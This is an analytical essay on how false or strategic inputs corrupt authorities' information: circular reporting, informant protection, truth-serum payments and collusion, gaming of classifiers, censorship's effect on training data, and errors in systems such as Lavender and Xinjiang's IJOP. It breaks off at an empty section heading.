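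Circular reporting occurs when one report reaches an authority by several routes and looks like several reports. Suppose a villager tells both a militia commander and a shopkeeper that a stranger with a rifle has moved in next door. The commander tells the army, and the shopkeeper tells the police, who pass the report on to the army. The army now has two matching reports from one villager. This is harder to notice when agencies hide their sources from each other. A summary can also conceal it. The US estimate of October 2002 attributed claims to multiple sources when they came almost entirely from a single source, Curveball.

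To detect circular reporting, an analyst has to trace each report back to the person who saw the event. Shared mistakes suggest a common source, because two people who each saw a house are unlikely to give the same wrong number for it. Software can automate some of this cross-checking, but it still needs data on where each report came from. Even two real witnesses may not be independent, for example if they are cousins on the same side of a feud.

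Authorities can check a report against a different kind of source, which is less likely to share its errors. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, received more than 100,000 messages about Russian movements through a chatbot. The agency says it compared them with drone observations, satellite data and its own intelligence before passing them to artillery units. This works well for tanks, which drones can film, but drone footage can't show whether a man belongs to a militia.

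### Waiting for a second accuser

When an accusation can't be checked from the air, an authority may wait until a second person makes it. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) showed how this can silence real victims. In its model, a powerful person may abuse several people, each of whom decides whether to report him. If the punishment is heavy compared with what he gains from the abuse, he has good reason to stop at one victim, because two accusations could convict him.

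Suppose he has abused Maria but not Elena. Maria wants to report him only if somebody else will too, because a lone accuser achieves little and may suffer for it. But since he has abused her, she has reason to think he spared the others, so she expects to be the only accuser and keeps quiet. If Elena has a grudge against him, she has no such reason to doubt that others will come forward. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse becomes common.

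One of Pei and Strulovici's remedies is a lighter punishment, which gives the abuser less reason to stop at one victim and so makes each accusation more informative. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) extends the argument to courts and shows that pooling several accusations into one judgment of guilt can make the witnesses' reports less informative. Both papers are theoretical and assume that abusers and victims calculate carefully, but they give an authority a reason to look for other evidence after one accusation instead of waiting for another accuser.

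### Why a predictable response endangers informers

An authority can also silence honest people by acting on their reports too reliably. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel explain why in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a theory of reports that nobody can verify. Its three parties could be an anti-corruption agency, an official who takes bribes and a clerk who knows about them. The official threatens to have the clerk beaten if inspectors ever come. He can't see whether the clerk has reported him, but if inspectors come only after a report, he can infer from their arrival that there was one.

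A simplified version of the argument shows how some randomness helps. Let h be the chance of an inspection if the clerk reports and l the chance if he keeps quiet. An inspection costs the official D, and carrying out the threat costs him k, perhaps because he could go to prison for it. If the threat works, it saves him (h − l) × D. But inspectors will sometimes come anyway, and he must then have a silent clerk beaten or nobody will believe his next threat. Threatening the clerk therefore pays only if:

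(h − l) × D > l × k

Suppose D is 20 and k is 50. If the agency inspects after every report and never otherwise, the threat spares the official a loss of 20, and he loses nothing by making it because he never has to carry it out. If the agency inspects after 60% of reports and in 20% of cases without one, the threat spares him a loss of only 8 on average and loses him 10, so he is better off not making it.

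The randomness also makes it harder for the official to tell who reported him. If he initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the clerk did, an inspection under the predictable policy makes him certain. Under the partly random policy, an inspection raises his estimate only to 25%.

The random policy also protects clerks who lie from reprisal by the people they accuse. But their lies have less effect, because a false report of a bribe now raises the chance of an inspection from 20% to 60% instead of from 0% to 100%. In Kalyvas's model of civil war, fear of reprisal deters malicious accusers as well as honest ones, so an authority that removes this fear should expect more reports of both kinds.

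The number of reports is a poor measure of wrongdoing, because it can rise when bribery increases, when people become more willing to report it, or when more people make malicious false reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel showed that an authority can still use unverifiable reports to judge whether a policy works, provided it accounts for how the policy changes what people report.

A partly random response also has to be tolerable for innocent people, since it will fall on some who were never accused and some who were falsely accused. An audit or a search may be acceptable, but an army can't bomb houses at random to protect its informants.

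### Neighbours' knowledge in Maharashtra

Authorities can also pay people for honest answers. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested this in Amravati, India. They asked small business owners, such as tailors and food sellers, which of their neighbours would profit most from a cash grant.

J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* describes a study of 1,345 households in 274 groups of about five neighbours. Two-thirds of the respondents had a relative or close friend in their group. After everyone had ranked the members of their group, the researchers gave $100 each to a randomly chosen third of the participants, so they could compare how businesses of the same rank did with and without the money.

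The neighbours' rankings were informative. On average, the grant earned its recipients 9.4% of its value a month, but those whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third earned 24% to 30%.

The researchers told half of the groups that the person they ranked highest would get extra tickets in the lottery for the grants. Respondents in these groups favoured their relatives and friends, and their rankings were 30% to 34% less accurate. The researchers also offered half of the participants payments for truthfulness, which earned an honest respondent about 100 rupees ($1.70) extra, or two-thirds of a day's wage. When grants were at stake, these payments more than doubled accuracy. Letting neighbours see each other's answers did little in that situation, although it helped when nothing was at stake.

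Even honest neighbours were far from perfect judges. Without money at stake, a business that the group ranked ten percentile points higher was only about 2.5 points higher on outcomes such as income and profits. The payments may not explain all of the improvement, because only the paid groups also had to predict each other's answers, which may have made them think harder.

VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019) says that payments virtually eliminated the temptation to lie for a favourite. The researchers' estimates of how far people overrated relatives when grants were at stake are too imprecise to confirm this. The evidence that payments improved accuracy overall is stronger.

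Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings but found a coding error in the comparison between neighbours' rankings and ordinary data. In the corrected results, owners placed in the top third by a prediction based on age, education, household size and similar facts earned 25.8% a month on the grant. Adding the neighbours' rankings to the prediction raised this to 37.8%. A lender who could use only one source would do better with the ordinary data, contrary to what the researchers first thought.

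### Paying for truth without checking it

The researchers paid respondents the same day, long before anyone could know which businesses would grow. They used the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a rule designed by the computer scientists Jens Witkowski and David Parkes that compares people's answers only with each other. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer.

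Suppose Asha has to say whether Ravi's food stall is the best business in the group. Another neighbour, Bina, has predicted that 30% of people will say yes. The rule raises Bina's figure to 40% if Asha says yes and lowers it to 20% if she says no. It then pays Asha according to how well the adjusted figure, y, predicts the answer of a third neighbour, Chand. Her score is:

2y − y² if Chand says yes, and 1 − y² if he says no

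If Asha thinks the stall is the best, she will expect others to have noticed its strengths too. If she puts the chance that Chand says yes at 50%, answering yes earns her 0.74 on average and answering no earns 0.66. If she thinks the stall is poor and puts the chance at 20%, yes earns 0.80 and no earns 0.84. In both cases, she earns slightly more by telling the truth, as long as the others do too. A second payment uses the same formula to reward her own prediction.

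Many respondents would have struggled with this arithmetic, so the researchers told them that they could do no better than tell the truth. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) had found in an earlier experiment that such a rule improved accuracy about as much as simply paying for answers that turned out to be right.

### How collusion defeats the payments

Because the rule rewards people for matching each other, a group can profit by agreeing on a lie. This is easiest to see in a simpler rule that treats each answer as a prediction of what the others will say. Suppose people are equally likely to think well or badly of a stall. Those who think well of it expect 70% of the others to agree, and those who think badly of it expect 30% of the others to think well of it. Using the formula above, the rule scores a yes as a prediction that 70% of the others will say yes, and a no as a prediction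 that 30% will.

In a group of five honest people, each scores 0.79 on average. If two of them agree to say yes whatever they think, each colluder's average falls to 0.76, but if three agree, it rises to 0.81. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives a general formula for the largest group that cannot gain by colluding. With the beliefs in this example, that group is two people out of five, or 40 out of 100. If the question were whether a man belongs to a militia, a family with three of the five places could earn money by falsely denouncing him.

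People can reach such an agreement without speaking to each other. For *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people to play an online game. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and then claimed to have one kind or the other. Under one payment rule, players earned $1.50 each if they all claimed the first kind and $1.20 if they all claimed the second, but only $0.91 on average if they were honest.

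When uniform claims paid better than honesty, most players settled on one claim regardless of what they had received. Under a changed rule that made uniform claims pay less, players stopped making them but didn't become honest. Most players told the truth when their pay did not depend on other people's answers.

Collusion was easier in the game than it would be in a single interview. The instructions presented a false claim as perfectly acceptable, and players could learn to coordinate over many rounds, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out. But regular informants also report many times, and unlike the players, they can talk to each other.

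The evidence is mixed on whether a related rule, the original Bayesian Truth Serum, makes people more candid. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists paid under this rule admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group did. *Does Truth Pay?* reports an experiment with 877 people in which those paid under the rule agreed with fewer embarrassing statements about themselves than those who received an ordinary payment, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

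The payments in Maharashtra also had to offset only a modest temptation to lie. An extra 100 rupees may matter more to someone than slightly improving a friend's chance in a lottery, but it won't matter more than the land they could gain from a rival's arrest.

### Penalties for false accusers

Where payments are too small to keep people honest, an authority can threaten to punish liars, but honest witnesses may fear the same punishment. Suppose a liar would gain 100 from a false accusation and has a 20% chance of being convicted for it. A penalty of 600 gives him an expected loss of 120, which is enough to deter him. Now suppose an honest witness values reporting a crime at 20 and sees a 5% chance that a court will wrongly convict her of lying. Her expected loss is 30, so she doesn't report the crime.

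A witness can reasonably fear being punished for an honest tip, because it is hard to prove why somebody gave it. An Afghan court sentenced a man to death over the Azizabad raid, but a later ruling overturned the verdict. An authority can reassure witnesses by punishing only proven lies, not every accusation it fails to confirm. But liars are then less likely to be convicted, so the penalty has to be higher to deter them.

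### Ratings for sources

Intelligence services can keep a record of how often each source has been right. NATO countries use a system in which a letter from A to F rates the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of each report. An F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability, and a 6 means that nobody can judge the report's credibility. The two ratings are separate because a reliable source may pass on a rumour, and a known liar may occasionally be right.

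A bad rating matters little to someone who wants to denounce one enemy and never report again. An honest villager reporting for the first time has no record either, so an officer who reads only reports from well-rated sources will ignore her, and she may not try again.

A liar can also earn a good rating with accurate reports about minor matters, then use it to make one important lie believable. Ratings also depend on how officers judge earlier reports. If an officer counts every arrest as a success, an informant whose reports get innocent people arrested will have an excellent record.

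### Verified identity in Ukraine

Rating a sender requires a history of reports, but an authority can check a sender's identity before the first report. Ukraine adopted this method after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Before adopting it, the interior ministry collected sightings of Russian troops through a chatbot on Telegram, a messaging app. According to a Business Insider article that IDnext reposted, Slava Banik, an official at the digital ministry, said these reports took a long time to check and Russian bots often flooded the service with disinformation.

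On 10 March 2022, Ukraine's digital ministry launched a chatbot called eVorog, or "e-Enemy". Interfax-Ukraine's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launches eVorog chatbot in Telegram* (2022) describes how it works. Users first confirm their identity through Diia, a government app. They then choose whether they are reporting soldiers or equipment, send a photo or video, and give the location. The login makes it much harder to flood the chatbot with false reports, because using a thousand accounts requires a thousand verified identities.

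In March 2025, the minister in charge, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainians had sent more than 660,000 reports, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*. He argued that the login guaranteed high-quality information because it showed that the reports came from real Ukrainians. But a real Ukrainian can make a mistake, work for Russia, or be forced by a Russian soldier to send a false report.

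Fedorov also said the service was still receiving hundreds of reports a week, far fewer than in the first year of the war. The average over the three years was about 4,200 a week. Fear may have contributed to the fall, but so may fatigue and a slower-moving front. The total number of reports is uncertain because a later announcement in Ukrinform's *Public intelligence* gave a similar figure, 674,000, for the number of people who had used the chatbot.

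Much of the information comes from occupied territory, where Russian forces can search people's phones. Fedorov said the ministry depersonalises the reports, but senders cannot check this. They also have to find the real chatbot. Dovidka.info, a Ukrainian information site, warns that Russians mass-produce fake Ukrainian chatbots to collect people's data, and the SSU has found clones of another of its chatbots. A convincing clone of a service with a login could give Russia the names of people willing to inform on its troops.

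Whether an identity check is worth the honest reports it deters depends partly on how many reports the staff can check. Suppose a tip line receives 100 reports a day, of which 15 are true, and a new login deters 80% of the people who send false reports and 40% of those who send true ones. That leaves 17 false reports and nine true ones. If the staff can check only 26 reports a day, they will find all nine true ones with the login, but would have found only about four by picking 26 at random from the original 100. If they could already check all 100, the login saves them time, but they lose six true reports a day.

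## When people learn the rule, and when models learn from frightened people

An officer who checks a tip tests whether one statement is true, but software that scores a whole population applies a pattern from past data, such as that people who make many phone calls tend to earn more. The pattern can fail even when every record is accurate, for example when people learn which behaviour counts and change theirs. People who fear the authorities can also distort the training data, the examples from which the software learns, before anyone has built a rule.

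### A cheap feature and a costly one

Computer scientists study the first problem as strategic classification. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, describe the standard version as a game in which the designer moves first by choosing a rule, f. Each person has some true features, x, such as the number of calls they make, and then decides which features, x′, to show. A rational person picks the x′ that maximises:

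f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is what the resulting decision is worth to that person, and c(x, x′) is the cost of showing x′ instead of x. The designer knows that people will adapt this way, and chooses the rule that sorts them most accurately after they do. Most of this research concerns people who want something, such as a loan or a college place. For someone who hopes to avoid arrest, f(x′) is the value of being left alone.

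Suppose an army lets genuine traders through its checkpoints without a search, which is worth 10 to anybody. It identifies traders from their phone records. In a normal week, a trader sends 60 texts and gets calls from 20 different people, while anyone else sends 20 texts and gets calls from eight. An extra text costs 0.1. An extra caller costs 1, because somebody else has to agree to ring. The army could use any of these rules:

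| Rule | What non-traders do | What traders do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 texts | Send 30 more, at a cost of 3 | Nothing | Everyone passes |
| At least 121 texts | Give up, because 101 more would cost 10.1 | Send 61 more, at a cost of 6.1 | Only traders pass, but each has to pay for it |
| At least 19 callers | Give up, because 11 more would cost 11 | Nothing | Only traders pass, at no cost |

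Suppose that one trader in ten has only eight callers. The 50-text rule sorts everyone correctly until people learn it, and then it is useless. The caller rule wrongly rejects a tenth of the traders from the start, but its error rate doesn't rise when people learn it. A designer who tested both rules only on past data would wrongly choose the 50-text rule.

### The phone experiment in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test a rule that accounts for manipulation. Lenders in Kenya already scored borrowers by how they used their phones, and about 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan. The researchers built an app that imitated these lenders' software. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as when people called or sent texts, but not what they said.

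The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, participants earned nothing for changing how they used their phones. In others, the app offered randomly chosen participants money to do more of one thing, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent, up to 250 shillings. Focus groups had already worked out the best ways to manipulate the behaviours, and staff discussed such methods with every participant.

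Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier than incoming ones. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to shift than simple averages. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

The researchers assumed that each further change costs more than the last. If changing a behaviour by d units costs ½ × a × d², and the rule pays b for each unit, a person gains b × d − ½ × a × d². The best choice is then:

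d = b / a

The table shows the two rules for identifying high earners, in US cents per action, with the estimated value of a for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule (b) | Rule that allows for manipulation (b) | Difficulty of changing it (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Texts between 6 and 10 p.m. | 0 | −0.121 | 0.058 |

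By this formula, the ordinary rule would lead a typical participant to make about one more call and send about 11 fewer texts. The other rule gives outgoing texts much less weight, so the participant would send about three fewer.

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they were high earners, or that they were intelligent or used their phones a lot. The researchers randomly decided which kind of rule the app applied and whether the participant could see it. Those who could see it also got a calculator that showed how much they would earn for any given behaviour. This table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), pooled across the three traits:

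| | Secret rule | Disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Rule that allows for manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing participants the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The new rule, which accounted for manipulation, had a 13% smaller error than the ordinary one when both were disclosed. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency increased error by about 8%, but that figure compares the new rule when disclosed with the ordinary rule when secret. Disclosing the new rule increased its own error by 13%.

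Secrecy may have worked partly because people guessed badly. High earners in the study made more calls and sent fewer texts than others. When the app told participants to act like high earners without showing them the rule, they tended to do the opposite, although these changes were too imprecise to rule out chance.

The results are based on only 216 to 252 weekly observations for each disclosed rule. The rules also predicted two of the three traits poorly, with a three-feature rule explaining less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people game a rule than of what a phone can reveal about its owner.

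The stakes were also small, with payments averaging about $3 a week. In the formula, behaviour changes in proportion to the reward, so a feature that few people bother to fake for $3 may be useless when the alternative is prison. An army can't easily measure the cost of faking each feature, since it can't pay insurgents to demonstrate how they would evade it. It could ask experts instead. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers were too low on the whole, but correlated with the measured costs at 0.75.

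### Why retraining may not catch up

A more common remedy is to let people adapt, collect new data and retrain the software. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this, using numbers chosen to show how badly it can go. Once people adapted, the ordinary rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961. Retraining cut it to 626 the first time and 8.4 the second. The rule that allowed for manipulation achieved an error of 1.94 without any retraining, and the ordinary rule took about 1,000 rounds to get close to that. When the designer used only the newest data, the process never settled, and the easily faked behaviour got a high weight in one round and a low weight in the next.

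The new rule performs this well only if the designer knows what manipulation costs. When the simulated designer thought it cost twice as much as it did, and overlooked links between behaviours, the error was 10.8. That is still far lower than the ordinary rule's error, but higher than the error after two rounds of retraining.

*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) adds that a rule can change the future cost of gaming it. For example, if having many callers gets people through a checkpoint, somebody may start selling calls. The paper proposes choosing a rule that accounts for a range of possible future costs, but the designer still has to guess the range.

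The participants in Nairobi also acted individually, but a group can easily change a feature that would be hard for one person to change alone. In the checkpoint example, 12 non-traders who don't normally speak could agree to ring one another once a week. Each would make 11 short calls, gain 11 callers and pass. Tricks can also spread by imitation, and *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) extends the theory to people who copy their peers. A trick may need only one person with inside knowledge to start spreading, such as one of the municipal officials who received Colombia's poverty formula.

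Keeping the rule secret makes manipulation harder, but *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people will still manipulate their features when they can't see the current rule. At a checkpoint, they can try to infer the rule by watching who gets searched.

### When people game the rule badly

People often misjudge a rule even when they can see it. A user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) found that people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The errors grew when the rule had more features or more unequal weights.

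Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that such mistakes can harm the designer, even though people who game a rule badly should be easier to catch. Some qualified people change too little or don't try, so the rule rejects them, while some unqualified people overestimate what the rule demands, change more than they need to, and pass.

Lv and colleagues describe two ways a rule designed for perfectly rational people can fail, which they call over-defence and under-defence. The 121-text rule over-defends because it assumes that every trader will send 61 extra texts. A trader who hasn't heard of the rule, or thinks the target is out of reach, stays at 60 and gets searched. Raising the threshold to stop cheats therefore penalises honest people who don't send extra texts. Under-defence is the opposite mistake. A man who is terrified of being searched might send 101 extra texts, although a calm person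 would calculate that the effort slightly outweighs the benefit, and the rule would then let him through.

Lv and colleagues propose adding these biases, including the tendency to fear losses more than value equal gains, to the designer's model of how people respond. Their method did well on synthetic and real datasets. It would be hard for a security service to apply because fear varies greatly between people, and those with most to hide may be the least typical.

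### Preference falsification as a data problem

Secrecy can help against gaming, but it may make the second fault worse, because people who don't know exactly what the authorities punish have reason to hide more than the rule requires. Social scientists call this preference falsification, which means hiding one's real views in public because showing them is dangerous. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) draws on the economist Timur Kuran's 1991 work on the subject. Under repression, people are unsure what others really think and would do. A public post can reduce that uncertainty and help people act together, so governments have a particular reason to suppress such posts.

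The same silence deprives a government's software of examples to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang combined an AI experiment with data on censorship in China and found that software meant to identify posts for censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises.

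In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) described an earlier draft of the study. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network that resembles Twitter, and scored them with a real political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company to approximate censors' methods. The study therefore tests how well software can do a censor's job, but it doesn't directly measure what Weibo's users believed.

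Yang also found that adding more data of the same kind helped little. A larger sample will include more of the complaints that people rarely post, but it still won't include those that nobody dares to post.

A crisis exposes this gap because people begin to say new things. The abstract of the 2023 draft, as it appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), described crises as times "when people reveal their true preferences". That may be too simple, since an angry crowd can also pressure people to exaggerate. But the software will do poorly on unfamiliar posts whether or not they are sincere.

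Suppose the censors' software catches 90% of the sensitive posts that resemble its training data and 30% of the others. If 95% of sensitive posts resemble the training data in a quiet month, the software catches 87% of all sensitive posts. If only half do in a crisis, it catches 60%. The censors could make the software flag posts more readily, but they would then delete more harmless ones. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats this trade-off as a dilemma for any authoritarian ruler.

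### Borrowing data from freer places

Farrell reports that Yang did make the experiment's software significantly more accurate by adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could openly write things that Weibo's users avoided. Yang and Roberts (2023) likewise argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to developers of AI for repression.

The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law is more sceptical of this remedy. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he argues that people inside China use homophones, puns and cultural references that rarely appear on Western platforms. He also says studies have found that foreign data cannot fully make up for the biased domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result, because foreign posts can improve the software without closing the gap. Some protests also leave little text to analyse. Law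 gives the example of demonstrators who held up blank sheets of paper to oppose China's strict COVID-19 rules.

Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that the authorities can't collect more examples of coded language there. But plain criticism is also missing from Chinese platforms, and Yang's experiment suggests that censors can improve their software by importing it. Following Law's advice may therefore protect the code words while helping censors recognise open dissent on Chinese platforms.

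Large language models have probably made the shortage of examples less serious since Yang's first draft, because developers can train them on text from all over the world. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, found that China's Communist Party was using such models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. A model trained on uncensored Chinese text already has part of the remedy that Yang tested, and it may also recognise a new pun from its context. But Yang argued in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the problem.

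Censorship also affects text from the wider internet. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and Yang noted that the government-backed encyclopaedia Baidu Baike had over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported six studies showing that governments' control of the media already affects what language models produce, through their training data. A foreign model adopted by a censor may therefore reproduce some of his own government's propaganda.

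People still do some of the censoring. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) counted more than 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements by companies in China between 2015 and 2022. Those years predate the latest language models, so the count is weak evidence of how many censors companies need now. But according to Law, human reviewers still make the final judgment on ambiguous posts. Their decisions could also be used to train models, though these examples would cover only what people have dared to post.

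### From censoring posts to finding people

Self-censorship should do more damage when a security service uses software to find people than when a censor uses the same software to find posts, at least if the service has only posts to work from. If an opponent of the government posts nothing, the censor loses nothing because there is no post to delete, but a security service looking for people who might lead a protest misses that person.

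Self-censorship also skews the data, because some people censor themselves more than others. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan that tested whether surveillance makes citizens censor themselves. The average effect was 3.3 percentage points, but Karpa traced all of it to people who followed foreign media. If they made up a fifth of the sample, for example, the effect among them would be about 16.5 points. A government that trained software on what people still said would miss many of its best-informed citizens' opinions, and might mistake their silence for contentment.

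A security service has one advantage over a censor because it can combine many posts by the same person. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but concluded that its main strength was profiling large numbers of users and sorting information. A system that is mediocre at judging single posts could therefore still help a security service decide whom to watch.

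Combining a person's posts also combines the mistakes made on each one. Suppose software catches 20% of critical posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent. It then has an 89% chance of flagging at least one of ten critical posts, but a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 300 harmless posts. Counting flags helps only a little. On average, a critic with ten critical posts and 290 harmless ones would get about five flags, and a harmless user with 300 posts would get three.

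A 2021 study by the political scientist Xu Xu, as summarised by PoliSciData, compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times and found that surveillance led to more targeted arrests. This fits Xu's theory that better monitoring helps a government identify its radical opponents. So preference falsification evidently doesn't make surveillance useless, but we can't tell from a rise in arrests how many of those arrested were radical opponents, or how many such opponents the police missed.

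### Behaviour that is harder to hide

Governments have long tried other ways to get around public silence. Farrell mentions petition systems and confidential opinion polls that only officials may read. These invite people to speak with less risk, though a frightened person may not trust a promise of confidentiality. A security service can also track where people go, what they buy and whom they call, instead of relying on what they say.

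Such behaviour is often harder to falsify than an opinion. A man can easily praise the government online, but if he stops meeting his fellow organisers, it becomes harder to organise anything. The results from Nairobi suggest that a designer should prefer behaviour that depends on other people or follows a complicated pattern. But behaviour that is hard to fake may still reveal little about what the authority wants to know. Two people who visit the same mosque or café every week may have opposite political views. And once the police start arresting people because of their movements, others will leave their phones at home, so the authority faces the first problem again.

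The training examples also remain a weakness. To learn which movements distinguish opponents from everyone else, software needs records of known opponents. The police mostly know the ones they have caught, who may have been careless or denounced by a neighbour. Careful opponents are missing from these records, much as complaints that nobody dares to post are missing from Weibo. If the police test the software on other people they have caught, it may look very accurate, because the test also leaves out careful opponents.

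## Where false inputs enter AI targeting and policing

Training data that leaves out careful opponents is one source of error in an AI-enabled control system. Other errors arise later, when an army or police force feeds the software phone records, officials' forms or drone video and acts on the results. Israel's Lavender scores people in Gaza largely from phone and contact data. China's policing platform in Xinjiang mostly applies simple rules to sensor data and officials' forms. The US military's Project Maven, in its early years, searched video for vehicles and people. Each system relies on people at different points, some of whom work for the authority using it.

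### Lavender's scores

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, described an Israeli system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. According to Democracy Now!, the system's list contained as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war that began in October 2023.

The software learned from data about known militants and looked for other people who resembled them. A 2021 book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had proposed such a machine. Its examples of signs to look for included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Few people can control who else joins a group chat. War also makes the other two signs much more common among people with no connection to Hamas, because families flee their homes and lose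 or share their phones.

Developers could also introduce errors by choosing the wrong training examples. One officer told Abraham that the data included civil defence workers, whom the officer did not consider militants. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers and militants' relatives, whose communication patterns resembled those of militants. It also marked people who shared a militant's name and nickname or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

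### What the 10% error rate measured

The reported error rate comes from a random sample of several hundred people on the list, which intelligence staff checked about two weeks into the war. They judged that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the list. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people on it, about 3,700 had no such affiliation. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone means that number could range from roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

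The staff probably relied on some of the same intelligence as the software, so a false record could have caused the same error in both the list and their check. They also tested the list at only one point in time, and Abraham's sources said that its length depended on where the army set the threshold for calling someone a Hamas operative. If commanders who wanted more targets lowered the threshold and added 10,000 people, of whom 70% were affiliated, the error rate for the whole list would rise from 10% to about 14% without any change to the software.

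Even when a man's score was correct, the army could kill the wrong person. A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could bomb them at home with their families. But a man on the list might have given his phone to his son, his brother or a friend, which one officer told Abraham happened often. Militants could also pass on their phones to mislead the army, but the officers mainly described ordinary sharing and loss.

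These errors compound. Suppose 90% of the people on the list are affiliated with Hamas, 90% of the phones are still with the right person, and 90% of the people tracked to a house are still there when the bomb lands. If the errors are independent, the attack hits an affiliated person only about 73% of the time (0.9³). The check of several hundred names covered only the first of these figures.

### Twenty seconds of review

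Officers had little chance of catching such mistakes. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male, according to an extract published by Longreads (2024). One officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at that speed, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per name. Checking the user's sex could catch a phone that a man had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother.

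Witnesses told a US congressional hearing in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, a person approves the strike, but the accounts differ on how much that person checked. Abraham's sources had some reason to blame the software and their commanders for strikes they had taken part in. But they also admitted to careless work of their own, and the military had an obvious interest in describing its checks as thorough.

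### Officials' forms in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data about the whole population of Xinjiang, a region in western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers and a security company reverse engineered a November 2017 copy of the app that officials use to send information to the platform and receive orders from it. The researchers did not log in, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but not the central system's data or workings.

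Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones supply some of the platform's data, and officials enter much of the rest, often after visiting people's homes. The platform seemed to work largely through simple if-then rules, but Human Rights Watch could not establish how much it also used more advanced analysis.

At petrol stations, equipment at the entrance reads a car's number plate, and the driver has to swipe an identity card. If the driver isn't the registered owner, the platform alerts an official, who must find out why and pick a reason from a menu, such as that the car was borrowed, rented or recently sold. The official then records whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. A seller who forgets to transfer the registration can therefore get the buyer investigated.

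The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention. Some of these depended on measurements, such as unusual electricity use. Others depended on an official's opinion, such as people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" or who avoided their neighbours and acted suspiciously. An official with a grudge could easily put somebody in one of these categories, and the platform's sensors could not disprove it.

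Avoiding surveillance was also treated as suspicious. The list included people who had given up their smartphones, and the platform sent officials to investigate phones, cars and identity cards that it had lost track of. Withholding data makes a person harder to find in most systems, but in Xinjiang a missing signal could lead to a visit from an official, whether the owner was hiding or had a broken phone.

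### Why officials report too many suspects

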